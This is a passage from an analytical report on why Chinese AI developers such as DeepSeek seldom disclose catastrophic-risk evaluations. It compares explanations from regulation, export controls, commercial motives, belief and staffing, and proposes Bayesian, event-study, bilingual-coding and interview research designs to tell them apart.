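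### European influence on the policy

DeepSeek's four risks match those in the EU's Code of Practice, except that DeepSeek leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. There are other similarities. EU law ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", and the technology site IT之家 reported that DeepSeek uses the phrase "high-impact dual-use capabilities". The Code also includes safety margins, comparisons with reference models and written reasons for a release.

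DeepSeek may have wanted a policy that European officials would recognise, since the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. But the policy leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which a company writing mainly for those officials would probably have included. DeepSeek also released the revised V4 Pro eleven days after enforcement began but didn't publish the policy until December.

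DeepSeek may have absorbed much of the EU's approach through Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, without worrying about a European fine. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red lines in a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A week earlier, Concordia AI had tested V4 Pro for the same risks, though it counted biology and chemistry separately, and it too left out radiological and nuclear weapons. The European AI Office had chosen Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on the qualifications of outside evaluators.

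### How much Beijing's signals explain

DeepSeek's policy looks much less like Framework 3.0. TC260 sorts dozens of risks by whether they come from the technology, its use or its wider effects on society. DeepSeek chose four severe risks and built release rules around them. Beijing may have encouraged the company to publish something, but it doesn't seem to have supplied the policy's design.

The timing is only weak evidence that the frameworks caused the change. DeepSeek published its policy about eleven weeks after Framework 3.0. A year earlier, it had released V3.2 about eleven weeks after Framework 2.0 without documenting any safety tests. If a voluntary framework were enough, the earlier one should have had some effect too. Framework 3.0 is more explicit about self-improvement, but by then the models were also more capable and outside criticism had increased.

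Beijing is more likely to have influenced the companies through the October export proposal, because the proposal could affect their right to release weights abroad. DeepSeek and MiniMax, the two companies that Yuyuan Tantian named as registered, both made important disclosures in early December. DeepSeek's policy also separates downloadable weights from online access, as the export proposal does.

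DeepSeek had a technical reason for that separation anyway, because its server filters aren't included with the weights. Tencent and Moonshot also disclosed safety measures, although Yuyuan Tantian didn't name them as registered. The registration requirements would be more informative than these coincidences in timing. If companies had to submit a safety assessment before releasing weights overseas, Beijing had a direct way to make them do one, but there is no public evidence that it did.

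## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

Even if the registration requirements became public, they could explain only a few disclosures from the last weeks of 2026. It is harder to explain why hundreds of earlier releases didn't cover catastrophic risk. The omission looks the same whether the company feared the US government, had no biologist or didn't care about the risk.

### Why silence is weak evidence

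An observation helps to choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. A release with no safety result is very likely under all five accounts. Suppose its probability is 95% if the export-control account is right and 97% if the staffing account is right. Observing one such release then barely changes the odds of the export-control account over the staffing account, multiplying them by 0.95 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.98.

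Counting more releases without safety disclosures doesn't solve the problem, because one company's decision to leave safety out of its reports can produce a hundred such releases. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, China Economic Review reported, but they came from nine companies, so they provide something closer to nine observations than 813. Treating each release as separate evidence would mean multiplying 0.98 by itself 813 times, which would favour the staffing account by more than ten million to one even though the two invented percentages hardly differ.

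### Observations on which the accounts disagree

The table lists observations that would be less ambiguous. Each entry is what a researcher should expect to see if the corresponding explanation were the main reason for a company's silence about catastrophic risk.

| Observation | Regulation | Export control | Commercial | Belief | Staffing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English versions of a report differ | More on content in Chinese | Alarming findings missing in English | Each version suits its customers | No difference | No difference, though one may be late |
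| US officials add a rival to the Entity List | No change | Less about dangers | No change unless customers leave | No change | No change |
| The company documents closed models better than open ones | Yes, on content, because public services need filing | No, since outsiders can't easily check closed models | Yes, if paying customers ask | Only if the closed models are stronger | No, the biggest launch gets the attention |
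| The company hires safety testers | More content tests | More tests, but few more published | Little change | Little change | More results within months |
| Private evaluations surface later | Content tests | Dangerous-capability tests with alarming results | Mostly poor scores | Few or none | Few or none |
| A large customer demands a risk report | No public change | A private report for the customer | A report soon afterwards | A short report | A delay, or an outside tester |

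Some of these observations would support an explanation if found but would barely weaken it if absent. For example, an alarming result that appeared only in the Chinese version of a report would be good evidence for the export-control account. Two identical versions would hardly count against that account, because US officials can have the Chinese version translated, and a careful company that feared them would cut the result from both.

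The row on the Entity List concerns a rival because companies that can still avoid being listed have more reason to become quiet.

Hiring is difficult to interpret because a company's decision to publish test results may lead it to hire testers, rather than the other way around. A better test would be a company that gains testers for another reason, such as buying a security start-up for its products, and then begins to publish results.

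Comparisons of open and closed models have a similar problem, because companies often keep their strongest model closed, and a stronger model gives them more to report. A fair comparison needs an open and a closed model of similar ability, launched by the same company within a few months of each other.

Researchers should also write down their predictions before reading the documents. Otherwise someone who favours the commercial account can explain a published hacking score as advertising and a missing one as fear of losing customers, so no observation would count against that account.

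### A worked example with two accounts

Political scientists often face this problem when they study a single decision. They use documents and interviews to reconstruct how it came about, a method called process tracing, and some now attach explicit probabilities to the evidence. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, treat a probability as a rational degree of belief given limited information, so they can apply it to an event that happens only once, such as a company's decision to leave out a chapter. In an appendix, they reworked Fairfield's earlier study of how unequal democracies tax economic elites, replacing its verbal tests of evidence with Bayesian ones.

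The calculation for two accounts, A and B, and a piece of evidence E is

updated odds = prior odds × P(E | A) ÷ P(E | B)

where P(E | A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is true.

Suppose a researcher is comparing the export-control account (A) with the staffing account (B) for one company. The evidence is a leaked document showing that the company finished a dangerous-capability evaluation before launch and left it out of the model report. The numbers below are illustrative.

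Before seeing the document, the researcher thinks a staff shortage is twice as likely an explanation as fear of US restrictions, so the prior odds of fear to shortage are 1 to 2. If these were the only possible explanations, fear of US restrictions would have a probability of about 33%.

The researcher estimates how likely such a leak would be under each explanation. A company that fears Washington might well run the test and hide the result, but few internal documents leak, so the estimate is 6%. A company without enough testers would rarely have a finished evaluation to hide, but it might have hired an outsider and then been too busy to write up the work, so the estimate is 1% rather than zero.

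The leak is six times as likely under the export-control account. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 2 by six gives updated odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%.

| Assumptions | Prior odds, A to B | Probability of the evidence under A and B | Updated odds, A to B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1 to 2 | 6% and 1% | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Researcher doubts A much more at the start | 1 to 10 | 6% and 1% | 0.6 to 1 | 38% |
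| Researcher has no preference at the start | 1 to 1 | 6% and 1% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Understaffed companies finish such tests more often | 1 to 2 | 6% and 3% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The leak is equally likely under both | 1 to 2 | 3% and 3% | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| No such document leaks | 1 to 2 | 94% and 99% | 0.47 to 1 | 32% |

Finding a leaked document raises the researcher's probability for the explanation from 33% to 75%, while finding none lowers it by only about a point. Suppose instead that leaks were common, with a 60% chance of finding a document if the explanation is true and a 10% chance if it is false. Finding one would still raise the probability to 75%, but finding none would lower it to 18%. A failed search is therefore informative only if the researcher had a good chance of finding something.

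The 75% also depends on leaving out the other accounts. Suppose the leak has a 5% probability under the commercial account, since a company might hide a poor result to protect its sales. If the researcher starts with 20% for export controls, 40% for staffing and 40% for commercial motives, the leak changes these to about 33%, 11% and 56%. The leak is strong evidence against a staff shortage, but it hardly helps distinguish fear of export controls from fear of losing customers. The contents of the evaluation would help more, since a high score for hacking and a poor score for refusing harmful requests would suggest different worries.

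Nobody can measure the 1% or the 6%, and other researchers have questioned whether the method is worth the effort. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) defends it against such doubts. For Chinese model reports, the exact percentages deserve little trust, but the calculation is still useful because it shows two people who disagree whether they started with different views or read the same document differently.

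### When several causes act together

A company can be short of testers and afraid of Washington at the same time. Bayes' rule still holds for explanations that overlap, but the odds between them don't show which one mattered more. A better comparison is between alternatives that exclude each other, such as "a staff shortage alone", "fear alone" and "both". The five explanations can apply, alone or together, in 31 ways, and each of the nine companies may have its own combination. In practice, a researcher would have to choose a few specific explanations to compare for each company.

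Even with perfect information, it may be impossible to say how much each cause contributes, because a company publishes a result only if it runs a test and then agrees to release the finding. If a company tests 10% of its models and publishes 20% of the results, 2% of its models have a published result.

| Change | Models tested | Results published | Models with a published result |
|---|---|---|---|
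| None | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Enough staff to test every model | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| No fear of publishing | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Hiring enough staff adds 18 percentage points by itself and removing the fear adds eight, but doing both adds 98. The silence therefore can't be divided into a percentage caused by understaffing and a percentage caused by fear.

A cause can also be hard to detect when another would have the same effect. If either American sanctions or uninterested customers would be enough to keep a company silent about catastrophic risk, lifting the sanctions alone would change nothing. A researcher who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the company had never worried about sanctions.

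One cause may also produce another. A company might have no biologist because its managers saw no commercial reason to hire one. A count of its staff would then seem to support the staffing explanation, even though the reason for the shortage was commercial. To tell the difference, a researcher would need to know whether the safety team asked for more people and, if managers refused, why.

Averages across companies can be misleading too. If a new US restriction leads three companies to disclose less and three others to publish evidence of their safeguards, the average may not change. Studies should follow each company over time as well as pooling the results, although nine companies is a very small sample.

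### An event study around US restrictions

An event study could compare all the model reports the nine companies released in the year before and the year after each decision to add a Chinese AI developer to the Entity List, beginning with Zhipu in January 2025. The Commerce Department publishes the dates of these decisions. Hugging Face also keeps a history of changes to its model pages, so a researcher could often see whether a company deleted a warning or a test result after a rival was listed.

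The comparison group would be Mistral and other open-weight developers outside China. Suppose the Chinese companies that weren't listed go from making ten statements a year about dangerous capabilities to making six, while the foreign developers go from ten to eleven. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, a fall of five statements a year. Subtracting the foreign trend removes influences that affected both groups, such as new benchmarks.

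Accounting researchers have used this approach to study corporate disclosure. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, studied American state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors on a company's behalf. Companies covered by the laws then disclosed more voluntarily, including more earnings forecasts, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had been discouraging some of them from disclosing more. States passed these laws in different years, so the researchers could compare companies whose lawsuit risk had changed with those whose risk hadn't.

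A before-and-after comparison would be weak for Chinese AI mainly because the companies disclosed so little to begin with. Suppose the share of releases with a safety result fell by half, from 3.6% to 1.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need nearly 1,300 releases from before the event and as many from after it. SemiAnalysis found only 857 in total. The study would have a better chance of detecting a change if it counted individual statements, including small changes to existing pages.

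A broad restriction, such as the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips, leaves no unaffected Chinese company for comparison. Nanos and colleagues also describe investors and suppliers becoming wary of anything related to China, so a company that became quieter that month might have been worried about its financing.

An event that affects some companies more than others may come on 10 January 2027, when the suspension of the rule on listed companies' affiliates ends. If the rule takes effect and the export-control explanation is right, Alibaba and Tencent, which have many subsidiaries, should start saying less relative to StepFun. Researchers could publish that prediction before the date and check it six months later.

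### A coded comparison of Chinese and English documents

For this study, researchers would collect pairs of documents about the same model or policy, one in Chinese and one in English, from launch announcements, model cards and company websites. They could, for example, compare DeepSeek's English explainer on its models, which the company presents as a way to protect users' right to know, with the Chinese version. About 60 pairs across all nine companies would be a reasonable first sample.

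Two bilingual readers would separately record whether each document covers content safety, dangerous capabilities and misalignment, and whether it gives results or only claims. They would judge coverage by the tests described rather than the headings. They would also record each document's publication date, since an English version released a month later may include work the company hadn't finished at launch.

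Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* is a useful precedent for scoring documents item by item, with the relevant passages quoted beside each score. The first item covers how DeepSeek acquires training data. The entry quotes statements about web pages, e-books and licensed datasets, but the score is zero. A bilingual study should record both what the company wrote and whether it meets the standard, because a vague sentence that appears in only one language is still a difference.

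The two readers will agree most of the time simply because most documents leave the subject out. Suppose each finds a dangerous-capability result in 4% of documents, and they agree on 95% of all documents. By chance alone they would agree on 92.3%. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.35

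A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.35 is poor even with 95% raw agreement. The readers would need to discuss their disagreements and improve the coding rules before anyone relied on the results.

Zhipu and MiniMax publish formal documents for Hong Kong investors in Chinese and English, and their lawyers have good reason to make the versions match. These documents could provide a baseline for ordinary translation differences. If the companies' model announcements differ much more between languages than these documents do, translation alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The study's main weakness is that many technical reports exist only in English, so the most important documents may have no Chinese version to compare.

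### Confidential interviews

Interviews are the most direct way to learn about motives. A researcher might approach 40 current and former employees, including safety testers, lawyers, public relations staff and the managers who approve releases. Former employees may speak more freely, though those who left unhappily could give a one-sided account.

Interview questions should be about a specific release, because a general question such as "Why doesn't your company discuss catastrophic risk?" invites a polished answer. The researcher could ask whether anyone proposed a biology test for a particular model, who decided against it, and whether an early draft of the report had a safety chapter. The researcher could also interview two people from the same company separately and compare their accounts. An old draft or a dated email would be better evidence than an interview, because people often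 remember a decision as more principled than it was.

Public statements are a poor substitute for interviews because people may hold things back. In the blog post that Zhang translated, the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu breaks off while describing a possible communist future, worried that the text "won't clear the censors otherwise". Most people who censor themselves leave no such sign. Company employees may also have signed confidentiality agreements.

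A list experiment could give respondents more protection. The researcher shows half of them four ordinary reasons for leaving something out of a report and asks how many applied at their company, but not which ones. The other half see the same four reasons plus a sensitive one, such as fear of American sanctions. If the first group averages 1.8 reasons and the second averages 2.1, about 30% of the second group probably counted the sensitive reason.

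This protection makes the answer much less precise. With 200 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10% to 50%. The nine companies may not have 400 people who know how managers approve a model report, so the method would suit a survey of AI engineers better than a study of the people who decide. A few long interviews with the decision-makers would probably reveal more, but the main weakness would still be that the most cautious companies are the least likely to let anyone talk.

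### DeepSeek's next model cards

The simplest study would check whether DeepSeek keeps its promise to include a statement about its risk assessment in every model card. This has become harder since 3 December. The next day, the Shanghai news site 观察者网 reported that the policy file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, although users had saved copies, and gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting an error, revising the policy or reconsidering it, so the removal is poor evidence for any of the five accounts.

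Researchers should first save a copy of the policy, then collect the card for each new general-purpose model on its launch day. They could give each card one point for each of the five parts of the statement that 程 describes, and record separately whether the card includes measurements, because a paragraph of assurances could earn all five points.

V4's card from April 2026 would get no points, so it provides a simple comparison within the company. Cards that Alibaba and MiniMax publish in the same months would show whether the whole industry was changing. That comparison is imperfect because the same officials or customers could be putting pressure on all of these companies. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce their advanced models' cyberattack abilities.

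The explanations lead to different predictions about DeepSeek's model cards. If DeepSeek fears US restrictions, its cards will probably give precise results for models that trail the frontier and vague ones for models that reach it. If the company is short of staff, the cards may come out late or rely heavily on outside testers, whatever the results. If commercial motives matter most, DeepSeek will probably publish the scores that compare well with competitors' and leave out the rest. Someone would need to test the open weights independently to find out what was missing.

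观察者网 reports that DeepSeek's policy calls for assessments at important stages of training and deployment and after major updates. An update like the August revision of V4 Pro should therefore get its own assessment, and a card that reuses an older model's results would be a warning sign. DeepSeek also describes five red lines across the four risk areas, so a detailed card could show how close the model came to each one.

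Even several years of cards would describe only one company, which is watched unusually closely. The policy is also missing, and if DeepSeek restores the file without the promise, a later card that lacks the statement won't break the current policy. Researchers should save the policy again on every launch day and score each card against both the December version and the version in force.
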